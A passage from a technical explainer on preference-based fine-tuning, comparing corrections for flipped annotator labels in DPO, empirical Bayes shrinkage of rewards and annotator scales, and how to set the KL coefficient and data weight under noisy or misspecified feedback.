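For a pair with a single label, as most of the team's pairs have, the robust loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no minimum, and the label's weight in each update never drops below 0.33. The margin stops growing only when other pairs pull against it or training ends. A gentler alternative is to maximize the exact likelihood of the recorded labels, log[(1 − ε)σ(βΔ) + εσ(−βΔ)]. It has the same optimum as robust DPO when labels are plentiful, but a label's influence on the update fades when the policy either fits the label well or strongly contradicts it.

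### What the correction costs

The corrected loss varies more from label to label. Its standard deviation is √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε) times the scaled margin, or 0.67 times at 20% flips and 2.4 times at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for policies that are linear in a fixed set of features. Under this bound, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean data. The factor is 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. With 20% flips, the team's 20,000 labels are equivalent to about 7,200 clean ones.

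The flipped labels themselves cause this loss of information. When two responses are close in quality, no unbiased estimate of the gap between them could be more precise. Leaving the training loss uncorrected only hides the problem, because it shrinks the signal along with the error.

How much the lost information should raise λ depends on how accurate the proxy would have been with clean labels. Suppose quality has variance 1 and clean labels would leave an error variance of 0.25. With 20% flips, the error variance of the corrected gaps rises to about 0.69, the reliability ρ falls from 0.80 to 0.59, and the rule λ = c/ρ raises λ by 36%. Ordinary DPO on the flipped labels has the effect of raising λ by at least 67%, which is too much. If clean labels would have left an error variance of 1, the right increase is 89%, and DPO's accidental shrinkage on close calls is too small. That shrinkage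 matches the right increase only when the clean-label error variance is 1 − 2ε, or 0.6, times the variance of quality.

It is therefore cleaner to correct the loss first and then set the KL coefficient β from the reliability of the corrected gaps. A team that switches to robust DPO and leaves β unchanged lets the policy move about twice as far, which for small moves means about four times the divergence.

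### A coefficient for each pair

A correction based on a single ε treats obvious and doubtful comparisons the same. Several methods instead vary β, each using a different signal of how informative the pairs are, but none takes ε as an input.

β-DPO, a method from 2024, uses the policy's own margins. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, it adjusts β from a running average of the margins in each batch. A clear pair and a doubtful pair in the same batch therefore share one coefficient, and the result depends on how many pairs the hardware processes at once.

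The same paper proposes ε-DPO, which sets β separately for each preference pair. (Its ε is the size of a perturbation and is unrelated to the noise rate.) The method estimates whether training with a slightly smaller β would separate the preferred response further from the rejected one. To avoid training another model, it approximates a smaller β by exaggerating the difference between the policy's and the reference's output scores, and a larger β by reducing that difference. If the separation grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller β. If it shrinks steadily, the pair gets the larger one. Otherwise β stays the same.

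This extrapolation changes the separation approximately in proportion to the margin Δ. It lowers β for pairs on which the policy has moved toward the label, which lets the policy move further, and raises β for pairs on which it has moved away. Training therefore pushes the policy slightly harder toward a flipped label that the policy contradicts. ε-DPO outperformed β-DPO and most other variants of DPO in the paper's tests, but its rule gives no protection against wrong labels.

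*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the signal from outside the policy. Three language models, each with three prompts, rate from 0 to 1 how large the difference between two responses is and how confident they are that the label is right. β rises linearly from 0.03 to 0.3 with the product of the two ratings. A pair rated 0.9 on both gets a β of about 0.25, and a pair rated 0.3 for size and 0.5 for confidence gets about 0.07.

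He et al. describe a larger β as stronger enforcement of the label. This is right early in training, when the first update on the clear pair is 3.5 times as strong as on the doubtful one. But the clear pair needs a margin of only 9 nats to express a 90% preference, while the doubtful pair needs 31. Once both margins pass about 9 nats, the doubtful pair gets the larger updates, so SP²DPO holds doubtful pairs back only if training stops early enough. Under the rule λ = c/ρ, less reliable pairs should have a higher coefficient, which is the opposite of SP²DPO's schedule.

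He et al. trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. SP²DPO achieved a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than ordinary DPO with a tuned β for two of the four models. It mainly saves the work of searching for β separately for each model.

### Reweighting and relabeling

Changing a label's weight also changes the fitted gap. Qu and colleagues show that if labels favoring A have weight g_A and labels favoring B have weight g_B, the gap becomes log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g_A/g_B), where q is the share of recorded labels that favor A. For the pair where 90% of people but only 74% of labels favor A, labels for A would need 3.2 times the weight of labels for B to restore the full gap of 2.20.

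Qu and colleagues train a small network to choose the weights from the policy's implicit rewards. Because they have no clean labels to train it on, they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the policy confidently prefers the same response under both versions. When 20% of the labels were flipped in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. When 40% were flipped in Anthropic's HH dialogues, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network gave both kinds nearly the same weight.

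*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the label counts as in ordinary DPO, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it counts as its opposite. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label by more than a set number of standard deviations. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. At the setting Luo and colleagues used for language models, no weight could fall below 0.54, so the most suspicious labels had almost no effect but were never reversed.

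*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the responses are effectively tied. The method subtracts the running average margin from the pair's own margin and divides by the running standard deviation. A high result favors "right", a low one favors "reversed", and one near zero leaves room for "tied". The loss combines the ordinary loss, the loss for the reversed label, and a loss that discourages any large margin. Training starts with ordinary DPO and phases in the correction, because the margins carry little information at first.

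Discounting or reversing minority labels makes the remaining labels look more consistent, so the fitted gaps grow and the policy moves further from the reference, as with robust DPO. The tie loss does the opposite and holds the policy near the reference. Discounting or reversing labels is risky because an honest minority vote on a close call looks just like a slip. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error in deciding whether a single label is flipped, assuming that the true gap is known and that the label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or not. The error is 10% for a gap of 2.2 noise scales and 27% for a gap of 1. Identifying every flip among 20,000 single labels would require gaps of about 10 noise scales, far larger than in ordinary preference data.

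### Experiments with injected flips

Luo and colleagues compared these approaches by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for two epochs at β = 0.01 on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They reversed some of the labels at random and gave robust and conservative DPO the exact share reversed. The table shows win rates, in percent, against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. A reward model judged answers to 2,000 prompts, and each figure averages three runs.

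| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Robust DPO recovered most of the loss when 10% of labels were flipped but only about a third of it at 30%, as one would expect given that the correction needs more labels as noise increases. Conservative DPO did worse than no correction at every noise level, which is consistent with its double shrinkage.

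Part of robust DPO's advantage may come from moving the policy further from the reference at the same β. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with a linear reward and random flips, the angle between the fitted and true preferences averaged 22 degrees for both ordinary and robust DPO over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The correction reduced the total error from 0.63 to 0.41 of the true reward's size, so all of its benefit came from restoring the reward's scale. A lower β would also have restored much of that scale. A fair comparison of the two losses would therefore match their divergence from the reference rather than β.

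PLC-DPO and reliability-weighted DPO beat ordinary DPO even when no labels had been flipped, so correcting injected flips can't be the only source of their gains. Luo and colleagues also checked which labels each method corrected. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels, but flipped pairs got no more than their proportional share. Reliability weighting directed 26–51% of its correction to flipped pairs, though it detected only about 30% of them. Cho and colleagues report better targeting for PLC-DPO, with an average "reversed" weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest when 20% of labels were flipped. Cho and colleagues' figures accumulate over training, while Luo and colleagues recomputed the weights from the final model, which may have fitted many of the wrong labels.

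With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, Cho and colleagues found that the benefit of PLC-DPO over DPO trained on the same labels depended on the dataset. With no added flips, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 63% on UltraFeedback and 73% on HH-Golden, a version of HH with better preferred answers, but only 50% on Nectar. Its win rate on Nectar rose to 57% with 20% of labels flipped and 72% with 30% flipped.

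Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch and used GPT-5.1 to compare each method's answers with those of ordinary DPO trained on the same flipped labels. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, robust DPO's win rate was 33 percentage points above its loss rate, and the learned weights raised this margin to 48 points. Conservative DPO's win rate was 22 points below its loss rate. On HH with 40% of labels flipped, the learned weights hardly distinguished good labels from bad, and their margin was 24 points, compared with 22 for robust DPO.

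The original test of robust DPO was much easier. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, average sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Sentiment is a simple target, so 10,000 noisy labels were enough to learn it. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model instead, raising the average from 0.78 to 0.87, but robust correction raised it to 0.94.

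### Misjudging the noise rate

Robust DPO is much more sensitive to overestimating ε than to underestimating it. Suppose again that 20% of labels flip and that A's recorded share is 74%, so the correct gap is 2.20. If the team assumes 10%, it fits a gap of 1.39, which is still closer than ordinary DPO gets. If it assumes 25%, it fits a gap of 3.89. If it assumes 30%, the corrected preference is 110%, and the loss falls without limit as the margin grows.

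Mistaking close calls for slips causes the same failure. If the team corrects for 20% flips when its annotators never slip, a response that wins 85% of votes would get an unlimited margin. The repeat test from the previous section is therefore worth running first. If it shows that flips affect at most 3% of labels, the correction enlarges the gap on a close call by only 6%, and ordinary DPO is good enough.

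In simulations without flipped labels, Luo and colleagues found a relative error of 0.16 for ordinary DPO, 0.18 for reliability weighting, 0.31 for the exact likelihood and 0.45 for robust DPO. The last two methods assumed some noise. They tuned every method on clean validation labels, which real teams don't have.

Chowdhury and colleagues did not know the noise rate in HH, so they tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it gave the best held-out accuracy. This was the lowest value they tried and well below the rate of inconsistent feedback reported for the dataset, perhaps because much of the inconsistency comes from pairs of responses that are close in quality. When they trained Llama-2-7B and used GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO at 0.1 improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

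### How real errors differ from random flips

Injected label flips are equally likely on easy and hard pairs and don't depend on the content of the responses, so they imitate misplaced clicks reasonably well. Real disagreement also includes close calls and tastes that annotators share, which the experiments test much less.

The datasets already contained label errors before the flips. Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model ranked 23% of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs opposite to their original labels. If 10% of the original labels were random errors, adding 20% flips would bring the true error rate to 26%, and a correction for 20% would be too small. Such hidden errors could explain why PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on "clean" labels. Another possible explanation is that the same reward model also judged most of the comparisons, so corrections that move labels toward its rankings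 would win more often whether or not the labels were wrong. In a smaller check without injected flips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred PLC-DPO to ordinary DPO 57% of the time on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, which suggests that the gains are not only due to the choice of judge.

Tests on human labels show smaller effects. When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH without adding label flips, PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. On MultiPref, its average "tied" weight was 0.081 for pairs on which all annotators agreed and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The weight is higher for ties, as it should be, but the difference is too small to identify individual ties.

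Errors linked to the content of responses are harder to correct. Luo and colleagues simulated annotators who flipped labels depending on a feature unrelated to quality, as might happen if annotators favored long answers. When that feature had a skewed distribution, the preferences fitted by both ordinary and robust DPO pointed 34 degrees away from the true ones, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the true labels. Reliability weighting reduced the angle only to 32 degrees. At a 40% flip rate, every method was off by about 58 degrees.

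Robust DPO can amplify such errors. If annotators share a preference for length and give a longer but worse response 65% of their votes, correcting for 20% random flips raises its apparent support to 75% and its reward advantage from 0.62 to 1.10 noise scales, so the policy moves almost twice as far toward the worse response.

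## Learning the prior strength from the data

The rule λ = c/ρ requires the proxy's reliability ρ, which correcting for flipped labels does not provide. A reward model trained on a limited number of close comparisons makes errors even if annotators make no mistakes. Empirical Bayes estimates how large such errors are compared with the real differences. It fits the parameters of a prior to the same data the prior is then applied to, and uses them to shrink noisy estimates. This tells a team training on feedback how far to shrink the reward, but not how to set λ, which should be lower for a shrunken reward than for a raw one.

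### Estimating the weight from the spread

Suppose four annotators rate each of 1,000 responses, and the team wants to know the average rating each response would get from unlimited annotators. Ratings of the same response have a variance of 0.48, so an average of four has a sampling variance V of 0.12. If all the responses were equally good, the 1,000 averages would also have a variance of about 0.12. Their actual variance is 0.16. The excess, 0.04, estimates τ², the variance of the true averages. (This τ is unrelated to Kruzhilov's stopping tolerance.)

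If the true averages and the errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate for a response keeps only a fraction w of its distance from the overall mean:

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V} = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.12} = 0.25$$

A response whose ratings average 0.8 above the overall mean therefore gets an estimate 0.2 above it. The raw averages have a mean squared error of 0.12, which is worse than the 0.04 from assigning every response the overall mean. The weighted estimates reduce the error to 0.03. With sixteen ratings per response, V would fall to 0.03 and the weight would rise to 0.57.

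Like ρ, the weight is real variance divided by total variance. Empirical Bayes can estimate this ratio without gold scores, but it requires more than one rating per response. With only one, the team could not separate the variance in quality from the noise. It also requires many responses. The standard error of the τ² estimate is about 0.007 with 1,000 responses, but it would be about 0.075 with ten, nearly twice the estimate itself. Moderate errors in τ² do little harm, though. In this example, using double the true τ² raises the mean squared error by 12%, and using half raises it by 6%.

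The team with 20,000 comparisons can apply the method to the 2,000 pairs that two annotators labeled. A label is +1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 if they prefer the second, and the order is randomized so that labels average zero. Each label then has a variance of 1, and if the annotators agree on 68% of pairs, their labels have a covariance of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. If annotators err independently, that covariance equals τ², the variance across pairs of the average label that the population of annotators would give. The weight is 0.36 for a pair with one label and 0.53 for a pair with two.

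This calculation uses only what the annotators have in common, so it works whether they disagree because of mistakes or close calls, but it also counts a shared bias as real quality. The 0.36 figure does not measure the proxy's reliability. A reward model pools evidence from thousands of comparisons, so its scores can be much more reliable than a single vote, though they can also be less reliable on unusual responses.

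### Scores from comparisons

Bradley–Terry scores are harder to shrink than averages, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, and they measure some gaps much better than others. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2018) illustrates this with American football, where teams mostly play within their own conference. A season's results can show clearly which of two teams in the same conference is better, but provide little evidence for comparing teams in different conferences.

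Suppose every team's score has a sampling variance of 0.5. Two teams in the same conference share uncertainty about their conference's strength, so their errors might have a covariance of 0.45. The gap between their scores then has a sampling variance of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9, or 0.1. If teams in different conferences have no covariance, the gap between their scores has a sampling variance of 1. If true gaps have a variance of 0.5, the weight should be 0.83 for the first gap and 0.33 for the second. Shrinking each score by its own variance would give both gaps the same weight.

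Ragain and colleagues therefore replace the single weight with a matrix. If Σ is the sampling covariance of the fitted scores γ̂, and the true scores have mean u and covariance A, the shrunken scores are

$$\hat\gamma_{\text{shrunk}} = (I - R)\,\hat\gamma + R\,u, \qquad R = \Sigma(\Sigma + A)^{-1}$$

For a single score, I − R reduces to τ²/(τ² + V). The matrix Σ depends on who plays whom, which the Bradley–Terry model does not specify, so the analyst has to assume how pairs are matched. In surveys and several sports, the shrunken scores predicted unseen comparisons better than ordinary maximum-likelihood scores.

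Shrinkage changes the gaps between scores more than their order. Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that if every score is equally precise, empirical Bayes leaves the ranking unchanged. When they rated 86 journals by how often they cite one another, empirical Bayes changed the top ten only by swapping two neighbours. In their simulations with 100 players, it improved the ranking modestly when players of similar ability tended to meet, and hardly at all when pairings were random. They measured success by rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps. The optimal policy depends on those gaps through e^(r/λ), so shrinkage can matter for RLHF even when the ranking stays the same.

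In preference data, most responses appear in only one comparison, and after a single win the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap between the two responses' scores is infinite. Maximum-likelihood scores are finite only if chains of wins connect every response to every other in both directions. A team therefore has to include the prior when it fits scores to individual responses, because it can't shrink infinite estimates afterwards.

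### A prior on the reward model's weights

A reward model computes all its scores from a shared set of weights θ, so it is natural to put the prior on θ. The prior is usually a normal distribution with mean zero and precision κ, the inverse of the variance. Papers often write this precision as λ, but it is not the KL coefficient. A large κ keeps the weights near zero and the reward gaps small.

To choose κ from the data, one can maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability of the recorded labels averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

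$$p(D \mid \kappa) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \kappa)\, d\theta$$

When κ is very small, most reward functions the prior allows have very large reward gaps in arbitrary directions and fit the labels badly. As κ increases, the allowed functions become flatter, and at very large values they all give each label a probability of about one half. The best value lies in between, and finding it requires no held-out data.

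The integral has no closed form for a reward model. The Laplace approximation replaces the logarithm of the integrand with a quadratic around its peak, θ̂, which gives

$$\log p(D \mid \kappa) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{P}{2}\log\kappa - \frac{1}{2}\log\det(H + \kappa I)$$

where P is the number of weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood. Holding H fixed and setting the derivative with respect to κ to zero gives

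$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2}\sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \kappa}$$

where the h_i are the eigenvalues of H. In direction i the prior variance is 1/κ and the sampling variance is 1/h_i, so each term of the sum is the familiar τ²/(τ² + V). With κ = 5, a direction that many comparisons inform, with h = 25, keeps 83% of its fitted value. A direction with h = 1 keeps 17%. A rare feature of responses thus shrinks far more than a common one, which no single KL coefficient could achieve.

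The matrix H is too big to compute for a large model. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, developers therefore usually restrict the approximation to the final linear layer or to a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. The paper also finds that model size and the checkpoint from which training starts most affect the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

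Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the approximation to an adapter on a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters, which gave each response's reward a variance as well as a mean. They subtracted a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the mean, then picked the response with the highest adjusted score from up to 12,500 samples per prompt. With the ordinary proxy, gold reward eventually fell as the number of samples grew. The uncertainty penalty reduced this overoptimization, and combining it with an ensemble worked better still.

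Yang and colleagues tested only part of the empirical Bayes recipe. They trained the proxy with a weight decay of zero, so the prior affected only the variances of the rewards, not the means. They also set the size of the penalty separately, trying several values.

Marginal likelihood may itself work poorly for setting the prior's strength when data are scarce. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (October 2026), Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera compared several ways of choosing the precision of the adapter's prior when fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, on four tasks with between 64 and 4,096 examples. Their own estimator gave a lower prediction loss than marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Searching for the best precision on validation data lowered the loss by a further 0.03–0.09 nats.

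The estimator uses the same logic as the covariance between two annotators. Label noise is independent across examples, so any correlation between the pretrained model's errors on different examples must come from something fine-tuning can learn. The size of that correlation indicates how much the weights should be expected to change. The method needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, but a reward model usually starts with a new, untrained output layer, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to that case.

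### Shrinking each annotator's scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies empirical Bayes to the annotators instead of the reward model's weights. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. On a scale from 0 to 100, some people use only the range from 60 to 80 and others the whole scale, and some are generous throughout. PEBS fits a line for each annotator j:

$$\text{rating} = a_j\,\hat r + b_j + \text{noise}$$

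The slope a_j is the change in annotator j's rating per unit of proxy reward, and the offset b_j is the annotator's baseline. Ordinary least squares gives a first estimate of both. PEBS then estimates τ², the variance between annotators in the true slopes or offsets, by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance. It pulls each estimate towards the population average, giving the annotator's own estimate a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where V is that estimate's sampling variance. PEBS does not change the reward model.

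Raj tested the method on 1,394 participants in PRISM, each with 6 to 144 ratings, using a proxy built on Qwen2.5-7B. The offsets had a between-person variance of 115.7, and individual ratings had a noise standard deviation of 23.5 points. For someone with six ratings, the sampling variance of the offset is 23.5²/6, or 92, and the weight is 0.56. For someone with 144 ratings, the weight is 0.97. The table gives the typical error in predicting held-out ratings.

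| Method | Error (rating points) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated proxy | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A line per person, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the 8.58% reduction comes from giving each person their own line, and shrinkage adds about 1.5 percentage points. The gain drops to 5.88% when the test ratings come from conversations not used in the fit. PEBS beats the common line once there are about five ratings per person, but does worse at around three. It lowered the error for 72% of participants and raised it for 28%. Shrinkage moves people with few ratings furthest towards the average, which is a concern if a minority group also has the least data. Grouping people by demographics would not replace individual lines, because age, region, education and similar traits explained almost none of the differences.

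Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and adding slopes reduced it by only another percentage point. But an offset shifts all of one annotator's ratings equally, so it cancels from every comparison and cannot change the optimal policy. Most of the improvement is therefore irrelevant to setting λ, which controls how far the policy moves.

Pair accuracy cannot improve either. A line with a positive slope preserves the order of any set of scores, so the response with the highest proxy reward remains the highest for every annotator. Raj found an accuracy of 68.34% with both PEBS and the common line. One of the 1,394 slopes was slightly negative, but this did not affect the figure. Only measures that depend on the size of the gaps between scores can improve. The loss on held-out preferences fell by 5.7% on average, though the median change was near zero and a minority of people accounted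 for the gain.

In a reinforcement-learning probe on PRISM, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed at a KL of 1 nat or more, while training on the PEBS reward did not collapse and ended 2.16 points higher according to a judge model. This result is the most relevant to λ, but PEBS may have prevented the collapse either through better calibration or through a stronger effective penalty, since a slope below 1 acts like a larger λ. Comparing PEBS with the uncorrected reward at several values of λ would distinguish between these explanations.

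In a different test, PEBS also failed on some base models. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five quality ratings, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they came from five raters. When the models were trained to predict coherence, PEBS cut the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium but raised it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. When the same models were trained on verbosity instead, the error on coherence fell by 42–43% for all four, while the error on verbosity rose by 33–84%. In the two clear failures, the predicted coherence scores were bunched around one or two values. This may explain the failures, because a slope is hard to estimate when the prediction barely varies, but Raj treats the bunching as a symptom and not an established cause.

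The method also assumes continuous ratings with roughly normal noise. A formula in the paper uses a few estimated variances to predict how much PEBS will help on a new dataset. Its predictions were accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of continuous data. On MultiPref, where annotators choose between two responses on a five-point scale, it predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Data from teams that collect comparisons is much more like MultiPref than PRISM.

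### Counting noise only once

PEBS and a prior on the reward model's weights both change the reward before policy training begins, but the rule λ = c/ρ applies to a raw proxy that hasn't been adjusted for its errors. If the team has already replaced the proxy with the expected gold reward given the data, the right coefficient is c. Dividing c by ρ as well discounts the same noise twice, which is equivalent to training on the raw proxy with λ = c/ρ².

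In the normal model from the section on the coefficient as a prior, this mistake loses a fraction (1 − ρ)² of the achievable net benefit. The table uses c = 0.05.

| ρ | Right λ, raw proxy | Right λ, shrunken reward | Effective λ if the team does both | Net benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.078 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 56% |

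The error is small for good proxies and serious for poor ones, which are exactly the proxies that lead people to add safeguards.

Double counting is easy to miss because methods that shrink rewards often aren't described as shrinkage. Weight decay, early stopping, and calibrating the proxy against ratings, as PEBS does, all keep reward gaps small. When a regression predicts ratings from a noisy score, the noise flattens the slope. If the slope would be 12 rating points per unit with a perfect proxy but is 6 with the actual one, the fitted slope already includes a reliability of 0.5. For the policy's purposes, this holds only if the regression compares responses to the same prompt. The calibrated reward is in rating points, so the team should express c in rating points per nat and use it as λ without further correction.

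An uncertainty penalty like that of Yang and colleagues also discounts the reward. Shrinking the mean, subtracting a multiple of the variance and raising λ can all compensate for the same shortage of data, so a team that does all three should have a separate reason for each. If the team can choose only one, shrinking the reward has an advantage over raising λ because it can discount poorly measured features more than well-measured ones.

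### Why marginal likelihood does not set λ

Marginal likelihood can choose the precision of a prior, but it cannot choose λ for a reward model, even though λ also acts as the strength of a prior. The probability of the labels does not depend on λ, which is also why tuning λ on held-out accuracy fails. Neither PEBS nor the Bayesian reward models described above use marginal likelihood to choose λ.

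One could instead take the Bayesian reading of the policy literally and choose the KL coefficient λ that maximizes the marginal likelihood. This likelihood is Z, the constant that normalizes the optimal policy, and it equals the average of e^(r/λ) over responses from the reference model. If two responses are equally likely and have rewards of 0 and −1, Z is 0.68 at λ = 1 and 0.95 at λ = 10, and it approaches 1 as λ grows. The best λ is therefore infinite, and the policy never moves from the reference model. Perrotta (2020), in *Practical Calibration of the Temperature Parameter in Gibbs Posteriors*, warns of the same problem in a more general setting, where choosing the weight on the data by maximizing the KL-penalized objective always gives a weight of zero.

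Adding 2 to both rewards reverses the result. Z is then 5.1 at λ = 1 and grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so the best coefficient is zero. The added constant doesn't change the optimal policy, so a criterion that depends on it contains no information about λ.

A prior on the weights doesn't let the data determine β in DPO either. Suppose the changes to the policy's weights have a normal prior with precision κ. For small changes, the log-ratio margins Δ are proportional to the weight changes, so the prior gives the scaled margins βΔ a variance proportional to β²/κ. Halving β and dividing κ by four therefore leaves the marginal likelihood the same.

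### When the noise model is wrong

Even for the reward, marginal likelihood is only as reliable as its noise model. In the example of the 1,000 responses, suppose the same annotator gives all four ratings of a response, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The averages now have a variance of 0.34, of which 0.04 is quality and 0.30 is error. But the variance among the four ratings of a response is only 0.24, so a team that assumed independent errors would estimate V as 0.06 and τ² as 0.28, and would use a weight of 0.82 instead of the correct 0.12.

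Generalized Bayesian inference offers a partial remedy. It raises the likelihood to a power η, the data weight, before combining it with the prior:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\, p(\theta)$$

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. At η = 0.5, the team's 20,000 comparisons count as 10,000. In the normal case, V becomes V/η, so with τ² = 0.04 and V = 0.12, setting η to 0.5 lowers the weight on the feedback from 0.25 to 0.14. Wu and Martin (2020) show in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that, in the normal case, η = 0.5 is an exact correction if the true error variance is twice what the model assumes. In practice the true variance is unknown, so η has to be estimated from the data.

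Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes chooses η by sequential prediction. For each candidate value, it fits the weighted posterior to the first observation and measures the expected loss on the second, then fits the first two and predicts the third, and so on. It chooses the value with the lowest total loss. Syring and Martin's posterior calibration instead tries to make 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. It resamples the data many times, computes a 95% interval from each resampled dataset, and checks how many intervals contain the estimate from the original data. If fewer than 95% do, it lowers η to widen the intervals, and if more do, it raises η. It repeats this until the proportion settles at 95%.

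Both methods require a lot of computation. Zafar and Nicholls note in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) that SafeBayes becomes infeasible with hundreds or thousands of observations if each fit is slow. With 20,000 comparisons and ten candidate values, it would need about 200,000 fits, which might be possible for a linear layer on fixed features but not for a whole reward model.

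Other methods need less computation. Perrotta fits the posterior to half the data and picks the η that best predicts the other half. In complex or misspecified regression models, this usually did about as well as SafeBayes in much less time. The method works for η but not for λ, because only η changes the reward model's predictions. Zafar and Nicholls simulate data from the fitted model and choose the smallest η at which the likelihood of the real data still looks typical of the simulations. They developed this method for one model of how word meanings change, and say that cases where it fails are easy to construct.

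### What a data weight can repair

Wu and Martin tested several methods by how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value. They first used linear regressions in which the noise varied with one predictor, although the model assumed it was constant. In the most severe case, with 400 observations, posterior calibration gave an average η of 0.53 and 95% coverage, while SafeBayes gave an average of 0.78 and 84% coverage. The estimates were centred correctly, so the intervals only needed to be wider.

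The results for logistic regression were much worse. The task was to find how much a patient's measurements must improve for the patient to have a 50% chance of reporting feeling better. The model assumed a logistic curve, but the true curve was a mixture of two normal curves. Moving those two curves further apart made the model more wrong. Each figure averages 500 simulated datasets of n patients.

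| Misspecification | n | Posterior calibration: η | Coverage | SafeBayes: η | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 0.90 | 94% | 0.79 | 95% |
| Mild | 400 | 0.91 | 91% | 0.82 | 93% |
| Moderate | 100 | 0.79 | 87% | 0.89 | 89% |
| Moderate | 400 | 0.90 | 62% | 0.83 | 65% |
| Severe | 100 | 0.96 | 74% | 0.89 | 75% |
| Severe | 400 | 0.82 | 24% | 0.89 | 29% |

Coverage fell as data accumulated because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. In the severe case with 400 patients, the typical error was about 0.50, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 to either side. Even so, neither method chose a small η. Posterior calibration could not detect the problem because it checks whether intervals contain the model's own estimate, which was itself wrong.

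Changing what the model fitted solved the problem. Wu and Martin replaced the logistic likelihood with a direct count of how many patients a threshold misclassifies. With posterior calibration, coverage in the severe case was then 97% at n = 100 and 96% at n = 400, with η at 0.41 and 0.23 respectively. The drawback was that the intervals were nearly three times as long at the larger sample size. SafeBayes kept η near 0.96, and its coverage was only 80% and 62%.

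The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on reward gaps, so the failure is relevant to preference data. Random label flips change the shape of the true curve, and lowering η would shrink the already understated gaps further. It is better to include the noise rate in the likelihood, as the exact-likelihood version of robust DPO does, and to use η only for what remains, such as errors correlated within an annotator's work.

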